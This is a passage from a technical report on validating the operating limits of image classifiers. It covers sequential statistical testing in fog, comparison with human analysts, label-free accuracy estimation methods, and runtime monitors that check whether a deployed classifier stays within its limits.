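The limit is level four, although the recogniser scored 91% at level five, with 546 of 600 images correct. A recogniser with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would score at least that well about 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that this one is better than 90%. With 600 images, a level needs at least 553 correct answers to pass. A tester who expects a close result should plan for more images from the start, because a score of 91% supports a true accuracy of at least 90% only with about 2,500 images.

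Setting separate tolerances for different kinds of error can move this limit considerably. Suppose that half the images at each level contain a tank, that every error is a missed tank, and that the recogniser must detect at least 90% of tanks. At level two it detects 282 of 300, with a lower bound of 91.2%. At level three it detects 270 of 300, but the lower bound is 86.7%, so the limit now falls after level two.

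### Why the order removes the need for a correction

Testing a classifier at several levels normally gives it several chances to pass by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains this problem for statistical tests in general. If the recogniser's true accuracy were just below 90% at all six levels, and the results were independent, six separate tests at 95% confidence would wrongly approve at least one level about 26% of the time.

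The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% risk by the number of tests. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes both this correction and the stopping rule, which is known as fixed sequence testing. With six levels, Bonferroni allows each test a risk of 0.83%. A recogniser with 90% accuracy would get 556 or more right about 1.5% of the time, which is above 0.83%, so level four would fail and the limit would be set after level three.

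Fixed sequence testing uses the full 5% at every level. *Learn then Test* (2021) shows how to use it to choose settings for prediction algorithms, and *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) includes a proof. For fog, the argument is as follows.

1. Let j be the mildest level at which the true accuracy is below 90%. Approving any level before j is correct.
2. The tester can reach a level beyond j only if level j passes.
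3. So every wrong approval, at j or later, requires level j to pass by luck.
4. The chance of that is at most 5%, and so is the chance of making any wrong approval at all.

The rule doesn't assume that results at different levels are independent, so the tester can add six densities of fog to the same 600 scenes. It also doesn't assume that accuracy falls steadily. If level three is harder than level four, the rule may stop too early, but the risk of a wrong approval stays the same.

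The guarantee holds only if the tester stops at the first failure. If level six had produced 590 correct answers after level five failed, the tester still couldn't approve it. Skipping failures would restore the extra chances of approving a level by luck, so the tester has to stop even when it feels wasteful. Researchers running drug trials face the same temptation when they measure several outcomes, and the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* includes the fixed-sequence method.

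### Gaps between levels and errors in reading the fog

Steady decline matters for fog between two tested levels, because approving everything up to level four assumes that accuracy between levels three and four is no worse than at level four. It also makes sense to put most of the levels in thin and moderate fog, where much of the loss can occur. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, the thinnest fog accounted for about a third of the total loss in a combined detection score. About 70% of the loss had occurred by the third fog level and over 90% by the sixth. A tester who measured only clear air and thick fog, and drew a straight line between them, would set the limit in fog that was much too thick.

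The operator then has to know how thick the fog is. Suppose level four in the invented example corresponds to a visibility of 700 metres, and the operator's instrument can read up to 20% too high. A reading of 700 metres could then mean a true visibility of only 583 metres, so the written limit should require a reading of at least 840 metres (700 × 1.2).

Without an instrument, the margin has to be larger. If operators judging by eye are sometimes wrong by a whole level, they should stop using the recogniser once the fog looks like level four, since it might be level five. Fog is patchy, and a good reading at the airfield may be wrong for a valley ten kilometres away. The limit also needs to be expressed as a physical quantity such as visibility. Pouladi and colleagues graded fog on a scale that isn't tied to one, and point out that other researchers' numbers on similar scales aren't comparable.

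### Two conditions at once

A classifier may pass in fog by day and in clear air at dusk, and still fail in fog at dusk. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated car approaching a stop sign in several extreme conditions at once, with a tree partly hiding the sign. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop. The detector's average confidence first rose above its threshold at 19.55 metres from the sign, dropped again, and stayed high only from about 8 metres. This is one deliberately severe case and doesn't show how common such failures are, but it is a good reason not to combine two limits that testers measured separately.

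With two conditions, there is no single order from mild to severe. Thick fog at noon may be easier or harder than thin fog at dusk. One solution, described in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022), is to hold one condition fixed and step along the other. *Learn then Test* allows several starting points if the permitted risk is divided among them.

In the invented example, the tester could run one sequence by day and another at dusk, each with a 2.5% risk of a wrong approval. A level then needs at least 555 correct answers out of 600 to pass. The daytime results are the same as before, and level four still passes with 556. Suppose the first three fog levels at dusk give 582, 561 and 543 correct answers. The third fails, so the limit is fog level four by day and level two at dusk. The overall risk of a wrong approval is still at most 5%.

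Each extra sequence reduces the risk available to the others, so with many conditions each level becomes harder to approve. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* mentions a more flexible method, sequential graphical testing, in which the tester plans in advance how to pass risk from one test to the next. For instance, approving level two by day could release some risk for testing level two at dusk.

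### Measuring again after an update

The limit applies only to the version of the classifier that the tester measured, because training on different data can change the curve a lot while barely changing the clean score. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on the unusual distortions in their own benchmark, LAION-C.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted images | 99.8% | 99.2% |
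| Stickers over the image | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |

Someone who checked only the top row would conclude that the update was slightly harmful. The gains also vary widely between distortions, so a tester couldn't have inferred much about the others from the improvement under one.

This update helped with every distortion, but not all updates do. Pouladi and colleagues used a separate program to clean foggy video before detection. On one video in the thickest fog, they scored tracking by subtracting misses, false alarms and mix-ups from a perfect 1. Cleaning raised the score of a detector trained on clear images from 0 to 0.639, but lowered the score of the same design trained half on foggy images from 0.578 to 0.108. One video is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is enough to show that a new image-cleaning step counts as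 an update, even if the classifier is unchanged.

Retesting also creates a risk that a model will be approved by luck. If a developer submits ten versions that are all just below the required accuracy, and each is tested on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. But if testers reuse the same images, the developer may end up adjusting the model to suit them. Testers should keep a set of images from the developer, replace it from time to time, and record how many versions have failed.

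After a small update, it is reasonable to retest only level four, where the old limit lies, if accuracy still falls as the fog thickens. Heavy training on thick fog may have changed that pattern, so a developer who has just trained the model this way should also retest the mild levels.

### A fixed floor or a comparison with the fallback

Pai's 10% is a fixed floor for performance that applies regardless of what else is available. Another approach is to check whether the classifier does better than the fallback in the same condition. The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions, because fog affects people as well as machines.

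The comparison needs a common measure of harm. The expected loss per image is

r × m × C_miss + (1 − r) × f × C_false + h

Here r is the share of images that contain the object, m is the miss rate, f is the false alarm rate on the other images, the C's are the losses from each miss and each false alarm, and h is the loss from using the method, such as delay. The expected-loss rule is to rely on the classifier in a condition if its loss there is lower than the fallback's.

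In another invented example, a drone searching a foggy sea for survivors takes 1,000 images, 50 of which show a person. The penalty is 100 units for a missed person and 1 for a false alarm, and h stays at zero.

| | Classifier | Human analyst |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| False alarms | 38 | 19 |
| Total loss | 10 × 100 + 38 = 1,038 | 15 × 100 + 19 = 1,519 |

The classifier finds 80% of the people, which is below the 90% floor, but the analyst finds only 70%. Enforcing the floor by giving the images to the analyst would leave five more people in the water.

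Switching off a classifier doesn't remove the risk, and a rule that ignores how the task will be done instead can increase it. People are less accurate than classifiers in some conditions. Shen and colleagues found that their three best models beat human accuracy under very heavy Gaussian noise, with Δv above 0.85, although people did better at lower levels. In the LAION-C tests, the best model was far more accurate than the best person when stickers covered the picture, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilt the picture from bent vertical lines. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 people averaged 87.1% in one of the tests with partly hidden objects, so a 90% accuracy floor would have excluded them too.

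The strongest argument for a floor is that a classifier can beat the fallback and still perform terribly. If the classifier finds 30% of pedestrians in a snowstorm and a tired driver finds 25%, the sensible decision is to stop the car. A classifier's errors are also systematic, so every vehicle that runs it may fail at the same spot, while different drivers tend to make different mistakes. Finally, a floor requires measuring only the classifier's accuracy, which helps because the fallback's accuracy in bad conditions is often unknown, as it is for the soldiers in the Maven comparison.

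The comparison also needs confidence bounds for both the classifier and the analyst. If the classifier's accuracy could be as low as 74% and the analyst's as high as 76%, the losses at those bounds become 1,338 and 1,219, and the ranking reverses. Both are best measured on the same foggy images, with the analyst working at normal speed. The human scores from laboratory tests are a poor substitute, because judging an image shown for 200 milliseconds is different from an analyst's job.

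The rescuers in the search example could also use both the classifier and the analyst. If they follow up every detection by either one, they miss only the people whom both miss, at most 10. There are at most 57 false alarms, so the loss is at most 1,057. It could be far lower if the classifier and the analyst tend to miss different people.

An accuracy floor suits uses in which stopping does little harm and a wrong answer does much more, such as a sorting line that can pause or a strike that can wait for clear weather. The comparison with the analyst suits uses in which waiting is itself harmful, such as looking for survivors or deciding which patients a doctor should see first. Even there, a commander or hospital should write down the error rate it is accepting, because a rescue crew that knows only that the classifier is better than the analyst doesn't know how many people it is still missing.

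## Estimating accuracy in conditions nobody has tested

Classifiers are always used in some conditions that nobody tested. A rescue team with a tested limit for fog will eventually fly through smoke, over a frozen lake or with a replacement camera. The tank recogniser's tests covered every pairing of levels in its grid but still left 1,008 of the 1,024 cells untried. The rescue team can either refuse to rely on its classifier in all untested conditions or estimate the accuracy there.

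Estimating accuracy without labels is tempting because images are much easier to collect than to label. A drone can send back thousands of pictures of a new valley in an afternoon, but labelling them may take weeks, and with enemy vehicles it may be impossible. Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled pictures, and the best come within two percentage points of the measured accuracy on some standard tests. All of them assume something about how the new pictures relate to the old ones.

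### What unlabelled pictures cannot reveal

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 pictures of a new valley, 600 as "tank" and 400 as "not a tank". If the 600 show real tanks and the 400 show none, its accuracy is 100%. But if the tanks were replaced with perfect inflatable decoys that produced identical pictures, the right answer for the 600 would be "not a tank", and its accuracy would be 40%.

Anything a program computes from the pictures, such as the classifier's confidence or the distance from its training data, is the same in both worlds, no matter how many pictures it has. An estimate of 70% would be wrong by 30 points in either world, and any other estimate would be wrong by more than 30 points in one of them.

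Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new pictures, one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new pictures only if further assumptions leave a single possible relation between those pictures and their labels, P(y | x).

Milder changes are ambiguous too, so ruling out decoys isn't enough. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of tanks and calls 20% of trucks tanks. On a test set with 500 of each, 450 of its 550 "tank" answers (82%) and 400 of its 450 "truck" answers (89%) are right. In a new area, 27% of its answers are "tank", which has at least two possible explanations.

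- Under covariate shift, each answer is as trustworthy as before, so accuracy is 0.27 × 82% + 0.73 × 89%, or about 87%.
- Under label shift, tanks and trucks look the same as before but only 10% of the vehicles are tanks, so accuracy is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 80%, or 81%.

Both readings fit the pictures. Garg and colleagues show that a method that estimates accuracy correctly under one of these shifts will be wrong under the other, so the tester has to know which shift has occurred before choosing a method.

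### Accuracy on the line

The first method uses the kind of trend line that Taori and colleagues drew through ImageNet models. With labelled results for many models both on familiar data and in fog, a tester can read off a new model's expected fog accuracy from its familiar score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that the points often fall almost exactly on a line, once both accuracies are on a probit scale:

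Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. For simulated fog on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the line accounted for 99% of the variation among 790 models (R² = 0.99).

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a = 0.834 and b = −0.228 for this fog. A model with 95% accuracy on clean pictures has a probit of 1.645, so its expected probit in fog is 0.834 × 1.645 − 0.228 = 1.144, which corresponds to 87% accuracy.

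Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why a line appears. Let each class be a round cloud of points with centre ±μ and spread σ, and let a linear classifier separate the classes along a direction θ of length 1. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ). Suppose the shift multiplies the centre by α, pushes it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Then

Φ⁻¹(new) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

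With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ. In 100,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.003, so the last term nearly vanishes and every classifier lies close to a line with slope α/γ. The theory requires Δ to be unrelated to what the classifier learned. If a classifier has learned to identify tanks by dry grass, a move to green jungle changes the feature it uses, and the last term can be large.

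The results fit the line much less closely in some of the paper's own tests. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, R² was only 0.44. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, to 95% at a new one. Models pretrained on other images sometimes followed a different line from those trained from scratch, which matters because most developers now start from a pretrained model.

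Later work found cases where the relation reverses, and models that score better on familiar data do worse on new data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports reversals on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) identified one cause by building it into a set of satellite images. They made world region a clue to the label, corrupted training labels with probability 0.5, and trained more than 400 models in various configurations. Among models that had memorised every label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar images went with lower accuracy on new images. The relation stayed positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the models had memorised the noise.

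A model has to use irrelevant details to memorise a wrong label, and those details may change in a new place. In a simplified linear version of the experiment, larger training sets with noisy labels raised accuracy under familiar conditions but lowered it after the shift. Few developers have labels this bad, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs.

A strong overall correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also hide a reversal within part of the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used an optimiser to search new data for images on which models that are more accurate on familiar data do worse. They then checked the result on models not used in the search. Across all 71,433 chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital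 system, the correlation was 0.86, but on 55,000 of them it was −0.60.

A model that is more accurate than another on familiar data can also be more accurate overall on new data, yet less accurate on most of it. In an invented example, model A is better than model B on familiar data. On 77% of the new pictures, A scores 70% and B scores 72%. On the other 23%, A scores 90% and B scores 70%. Overall, A scores 74.6% on the new pictures and B scores 71.5%.

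The optimiser found something other than difficult pictures, although any search for bad subsets can be expected to find some. Random subsets kept the positive relation, and the pictures that models most often got wrong showed almost no relation. The subsets it found also had recognisable content. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. At a new wildlife camera, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots. The problem varies a lot, though, and in a set of sketches the subset with a reversed relation was only 6% of the data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that the line appears because popular benchmarks leave out the shifts that would harm models relying on shortcuts.

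A more basic problem with using the line to set a limit is that drawing it requires labelled results from the new condition. A developer who has tested ten earlier versions of a classifier in snow can use the line to make a first guess at the eleventh version's accuracy there. But the developer can't draw a line for smoke if nobody has tested any model in smoke.

### Estimates from confidence

Garg and colleagues' own method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), needs only one model and unlabelled pictures from the new condition. It has three steps.

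1. Run the classifier on labelled familiar pictures and record its error rate and its confidence in each answer.
2. Choose the threshold that makes the share of answers below it equal the error rate.
3. Run the classifier on the new pictures. The share below the same threshold is the estimated error rate.

If a classifier gets 50 of 1,000 clear pictures wrong, the threshold goes just above the 50 lowest scores, say at 0.62. If 640 of 2,000 unlabelled foggy pictures then score below 0.62, the estimated error rate in fog is 32%. The method assumes that the number of pictures scoring below the threshold still matches the number of errors after the shift, though they needn't be the same pictures.

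The table gives the average distance between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. It compares ATC, using a score based on all the class probabilities, with the simpler method of taking average confidence as the estimate. Both methods use confidence scores adjusted on familiar data.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, new photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, simulated corruptions | 8.5 | 4.9 |
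| 17 living classes, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 17 living classes, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 non-living classes, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| 26 non-living classes, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

"New kinds" are types within a known class that were missing from training, such as an unfamiliar breed for a classifier that knows dogs. A new model of tank presents the same problem for a tank recogniser, and an accuracy estimate that is typically off by 11 or 18 points is no basis for relying on the recogniser. These averages also don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low. An estimate ten points too high leads to unsafe use, while an equal error in the other direction leads to needless caution, so a tester who checks the method should record how far it overestimates. Garg and colleagues describe a simple case in which ATC overestimates accuracy because the reliable feature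 that separates two classes becomes weaker in the new data.

### Estimates from agreement

Baek and colleagues estimate the line without labels. They measure how often two neural networks give the same answer, which requires only unlabelled pictures. When the networks' accuracies lay on a line, agreement between pairs of networks also lay on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. In such cases, a tester can use the agreement line to estimate the accuracy line.

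1. Collect several networks trained for the same task.
2. For each pair, measure agreement on familiar pictures and on the new ones.
3. Convert the figures to the probit scale and fit a line.
4. Put the classifier's familiar accuracy into the equation of that line.

A refined version of the method uses each network's own agreement with the others. The table shows the average error of this version and of ATC, in percentage points, and how well a line fitted the agreement figures.

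| New data | R² of the agreement line | Agreement method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated fog | 0.996 | 1.45 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, simulated snow | 0.974 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected pictures) | 0.996 | 3.93 | 4.35 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |

Unlike ATC, the method has a warning sign. If the agreement figures don't fall on a line, as with the last two datasets, the tester knows to distrust the estimate.

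However, a good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. On CIFAR-10.2 the agreement figures fitted a line almost perfectly, but the true accuracies followed a different line. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original pictures, the agreement line predicts 87.6% on the new ones, while the line through the true accuracies gives 83.6%. Nobody could have detected this four-point overestimate from the unlabelled pictures alone.

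Agreement between networks can be misleading when they share the same mistakes. If every network in the collection learned to recognise tanks from the same wrecks on the same firing range, they may all call a burnt-out bus a tank, and their agreement would count as evidence of accuracy. Using networks from different developers might reduce this risk, though networks trained on the same pictures can share mistakes whatever their design. The match between the two lines also held only for neural networks. Simpler models, such as random forests, had different slopes for agreement and accuracy.

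A developer without a collection of networks can save copies of one network during training and compare those. Accuracy estimates made this way were off by an average of 2.19 points on one set of newly collected pictures and 3.61 on another.

Some measures don't need pictures from the new condition. One is sharpness, which describes how much small changes to a network's internal parameters increase its errors. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested many such measures on three network designs in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*. They found that measures that predicted results well on clean pictures didn't reliably do so on corrupted ones. Their main selection test looked for the model with the smallest gap between training accuracy and accuracy on corrupted pictures. A model that is inaccurate on both can have a small gap, so even a measure that passes this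 test doesn't provide an accuracy figure that could be used in a limit.

### The Suitability Filter

The methods so far produce an estimate and leave the decision to the tester. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test and a verdict. The filter checks whether a classifier's accuracy on a user's unlabelled data falls below its test accuracy by more than a stated margin m.

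1. The developer sets aside labelled familiar data that played no part in training or testing.
2. For each of these inputs, a program records twelve signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest probability, the gap between its top two classes and the energy score.
3. A logistic regression learns to turn the signals into a probability that the answer is correct.
4. The program averages these probabilities over the test data and over the user's data, which gives two estimated accuracies.
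5. A non-inferiority test asks whether the user's estimate is convincingly above the test estimate minus m. If so, the verdict is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

The test starts from the assumption that the classifier is too inaccurate for the user's data, so the evidence has to overturn it. The statistic is

t = (user's estimate + m − test estimate) / √(s²_test/n_test + s²_user/n_user)

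where s is the standard deviation of the correctness probabilities and n is the number of inputs. Suppose the estimates are 92% on 2,000 test images and 90% on 1,000 of the user's, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.18. With a margin of five points, the numerator is 3 points and the denominator about 0.7, so t is about 4.5. That is well above the 1.65 needed at the 5% level, and the verdict is "suitable". With only 50 images from the user, t would be about 1.2 and the verdict "inconclusive". That verdict can therefore mean a bad classifier or too few images, and the user can't tell which from the verdict alone.

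The largest experiment had nearly 29,000 runs on satellite images, sorted by year and region, with a margin of zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the roughly 8,400 runs where the classifier's true accuracy on the user's images was more than three percentage points below its test accuracy. It made some mistakes when the loss was smaller. When the classifier did more than three points better on the user's images than in testing, the filter returned "suitable" over 80% of the time.

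The 8,400 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They reused 46 sets of user images and three trained models, and each pairing of a model with a set appeared 210 times with different test data, so there were about 40 distinct pairings. Forty independent successes would still allow a failure rate of up to 7% at 95% confidence, and these weren't independent, because the sets overlap (one holds all images from 2016, another the European images from 2016). The result is promising for satellite images, but about 40 pairings without a failure can't support a strict limit elsewhere.

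Like any test that allows a set drop from the clean score, the filter can also approve a classifier whose clean score was already low. The classifiers were right only 51–66% of the time on the familiar satellite images, so the user also needs to set a minimum accuracy.

### The filter's calibration assumption

The 5% limit on false approvals holds for true accuracy only if the correctness probabilities are calibrated on both datasets, meaning that their average equals the true accuracy. Let δ be the estimated accuracy minus the true one. If δ isn't zero, the filter has to use a corrected margin:

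m′ = m + δ_test − δ_user

In the example above, suppose the estimate for the test images is exact but the classifier's true accuracy on the user's images is 84% instead of the estimated 90%. Then δ_user is 6 points, and the true loss is 8 points, more than the margin of 5. The uncorrected filter still returns "suitable", and collecting more unlabelled images would only raise t. The corrected margin is 5 + 0 − 6, or −1, so the user's estimate would have to exceed the test estimate by at least one point. The verdict becomes "inconclusive" because it doesn't.

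Nobody can calculate δ_user without labels from the user's condition. Pouget and colleagues suggest collecting a small labelled sample from time to time, and say the filter has no guarantee unless these errors are known. They left the margin uncorrected in their main experiments. On the satellite images, the filter often overestimated accuracy on the user's data, and the overestimate tended to grow as true accuracy fell. It grew more slowly than the accuracy loss, so the filter still caught the large losses. There is no reason to expect the overestimate to grow more slowly than the loss when a classifier stays confident while mistaking a new type of truck for a tank.

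Pouget and colleagues also exclude label shift and uses in which each answer must be safe. The filter is a sensible check for a company that sorts photographs, but for a drone flying over a town it could serve as one of several alarms.

### Distance from the training data

Toxicologists use models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure, partly to avoid animal tests. They restrict each model to an "applicability domain", the range of chemicals for which its predictions count as reliable. In 2004, the OECD's member countries adopted principles that call for every such model to have a defined domain. The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, accepts a prediction in place of a test only if the chemical falls inside the model's domain and other conditions are met.

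The simplest domain is a range for each measured property, such as molecular weight. Another common method calculates the leverage of a new chemical, which grows with its distance from the middle of the training data. With one property it is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of training chemicals, x̄ is their average and x is the new chemical's value. A common rule rejects a chemical if h exceeds 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of properties. Suppose 100 training chemicals have an average fat solubility of 2 on the usual logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The cut-off is 0.06, so the model may be used for values from about −1.4 to 5.4. A chemical at 6 has a leverage of 0.08 and needs a laboratory test.

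Estimating accuracy from distance assumes that similar things behave alike, and chemistry has well-known exceptions. Methanol and ethanol differ by only one carbon and two hydrogen atoms, yet a small drink of methanol can blind a person. Chemists call such a large difference in effect between similar molecules an activity cliff. A domain defined by structure alone will include the molecules on both sides of the cliff.

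With images, it is also hard to choose what to measure. Two pictures of the same tank can differ in almost every pixel, while two different vehicles can look nearly identical through fog. Distance in a network's internal features isn't a reliable measure either, since the Mahalanobis distance was larger for familiar objects than for novel ones when both were heavily corrupted. Even a physical distance can be too crude. In Shaya's radar tests, accuracy ranged from 37% to 73% at angles that were all 15 degrees from the nearest training angle.

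Distance from tested conditions is most useful for estimating accuracy when testers have already measured how accuracy falls as that distance grows. If a recogniser is right 93% of the time at a visibility of 1 kilometre and 91% at 800 metres, an estimate of 92% at 900 metres is reasonable. Those two measurements are a poor basis for predicting accuracy at 300 metres, because earlier tests showed that accuracy can fall slowly at first and then collapse.

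### Worst-case bounds

A cautious tester might prefer a guarantee for every shift up to a certain size. Miller and colleagues describe the classical form:

|familiar accuracy − new accuracy| ≤ d

Here d is a distance between the two sets of conditions, such as the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any one event's probability between the old and new data. "The classifier is right" is such an event, so the classifier's accuracy can't change by more than d.

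The bound is loose for the classifier from the foggy coast. Its accuracy was 95% on the developer's test set, where 10% of images were foggy, but on the coast 60% are. If clear and foggy images otherwise stay the same, d is 0.5, and the bound places accuracy on the coast between 45% and 100%. The true figure is 80%. The test set contained no smoke, so for smoky images d is 1 and the bound allows anything from 0% to 100%.

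The valley of decoys shows why nobody can simply improve the formula. In the second world, 60% of its pictures have a different right answer, so d is 0.6, and accuracy falls by the full 60 points that the bound allows. Because the bound has to cover that case, it is useless for milder ones. Measuring d also requires comparing the right answers, because a program that compares only the pictures would report a distance of zero between the two worlds.

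A narrower assumption gives a better bound. If no kind of image becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the error rate can't rise by more than a factor of k. Fog becomes six times as common on the coast, so the classifier's 5% error rate can rise to at most 30%, which leaves an accuracy of at least 70%. Allowing for chance in the developer's 1,000 test images raises the 5% to about 6.3% at 95% confidence, which raises the bound on errors to 38%. This is worse than the 26.5% from bounding clear and foggy images separately. The factor k is mainly useful when nobody recorded which test images were foggy. It gives no bound for a condition that the test left out, because k is then infinite.

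### When an estimate may change the limit

Estimates are better grounds for narrowing a limit than for widening one. If ATC estimates 70% accuracy in a valley where the limit requires 90%, the drone unit should stop relying on the recogniser there until somebody has labelled some images. If the estimate was a false alarm, the unit loses some use of the recogniser, which it can restore later. But a team searching for survivors shouldn't switch off its classifier because of an estimate that is often off by ten points, unless it has a better way to search.

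A high accuracy estimate should almost never be enough to widen a limit. The reasonable exceptions fall between tested conditions, such as a visibility between two levels that passed, or a new mixture of conditions that each passed separately. Even then, the tester should first try the estimation method on conditions with known results and subtract its largest overestimate from the new estimate. Suppose ATC estimates 94% accuracy in dust, but its estimates were up to six points too high in eight conditions where testers had labelled data. Subtracting six points gives 88%, which fails a 90% requirement, and even the 88% assumes that dust resembles those eight conditions.

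Labeling some images from an untested condition often takes less effort than settling whether to trust an estimate. If the classifier gets 29 independent images from dusty conditions all right, that supports an accuracy of at least 90% in dust at 95% confidence, without any assumption about how dust resembles fog. A tester with 30 untested conditions and time to label images from only five can use the estimates to choose which five, starting with those where the estimate is close to the required accuracy or where two estimation methods disagree.

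A 99% accuracy requirement is hard to verify where true labels may never arrive, because verifying it takes at least 299 of them. A drone unit watching enemy vehicles in a new country could go months without enough labels. It might still use the recogniser to prioritise where analysts look, since they would examine the pictures anyway. But an estimate based on unlabelled pictures, however many there are, can't justify acting on a detection that no analyst has checked.

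## Keeping the system within its limit in use

A drone unit can break a sound limit, such as "use the recogniser only when the visibility instrument reads at least 840 metres", because nobody checked the instrument in fog. A monitor therefore has to check the limit while the system runs. It is hard to build one that rejects many wrong answers without also rejecting too many right ones.

### Three kinds of monitor

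Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by the evidence they use.

- A condition monitor (they call it an ODD monitor) compares measured facts about the situation, such as position or visibility, with the written limit.
- An input monitor (OOD) compares each input with the training data before the model runs.
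- A model monitor (OMS, for "out of model scope") examines the model's output or internal values for signs that an answer is wrong. This group includes confidence thresholds and most of the novelty detectors that other researchers label OOD.

In fog, a visibility meter gives a low reading, an input monitor may register low contrast, and a model monitor may register low confidence. But the meter can't detect an unfamiliar vehicle in clear air, an input monitor may reject unusual images that the model would have classified correctly, and a model monitor will let through errors that the model makes with high confidence.

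Dario and colleagues tried all three monitors on a small network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. Their condition monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within a standard approach path. The input monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected values that were extreme for the training set. The model monitor recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections and rejected anything outside it. They tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

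| Monitors | Wrong and accepted, share of all pictures | Right but rejected, share of all pictures | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Condition | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Condition and model | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors stopped about half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three kinds complement one another. But the last column shows that a crew acting on an accepted detection would still find it wrong 17.7% of the time, barely less often than with no monitor. Most of the benefit came from answering less often. The monitors rejected 40.8% of the pictures, which stopped errors on 9.7% of all pictures. Rejecting that many at random would have stopped errors on 8.2%.

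These monitors were simple, and the test was strict because a detection counted as correct only if it overlapped the true runway by at least 70%. The condition monitor is also designed to reject pictures that lie outside the approach path, whether or not the network gets them right. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too much for safety-critical use.

The researchers then added fog, blur, noise and extra brightness to the pictures. In the heaviest fog, the network still classified 70.7% of the pictures correctly, but the input monitor rejected 94.7% of them. It stopped nearly every error and nearly every correct answer, so it detected fog but didn't show which foggy pictures the network could handle. With frosted-glass blur at the middle severity, the network was wrong on 38.6% of pictures and the monitor stopped only about a sixth of those errors, presumably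 because this blur changes the four measured properties very little.

The model monitor performed worst under heavy noise, where the network was wrong on 81.6% of pictures. The monitor rejected about 6% of the pictures the network got wrong and 46% of those it got right. A likely reason is that the monitor checks the values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to check when noise hides the runway completely and the network detects nothing. A threshold on a tank detector's confidence has the same weakness, because a missed tank has no confidence score.

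The condition monitor couldn't respond to any of these changes. The written limit ruled out fog and rain, but the dataset recorded no weather, so the monitor checked only position and attitude. Anyone who writes a limit should name the sensor or person that will check each term in it.

### Comparing recent inputs with the training data

SafeML is an input monitor that works on batches. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues proposed it in *SafeML* (2020). It runs in four steps.

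1. Before use, the developer records how the training inputs of each class are distributed on chosen features.
2. During use, the program collects a buffer of recent inputs and groups them by the class the classifier gave them.
3. For each class and feature, it calculates a statistical distance between the buffer and the training inputs.
4. If the distance is small, the system carries on. If it is moderate, the program collects more data, and if it is large, a person takes over.

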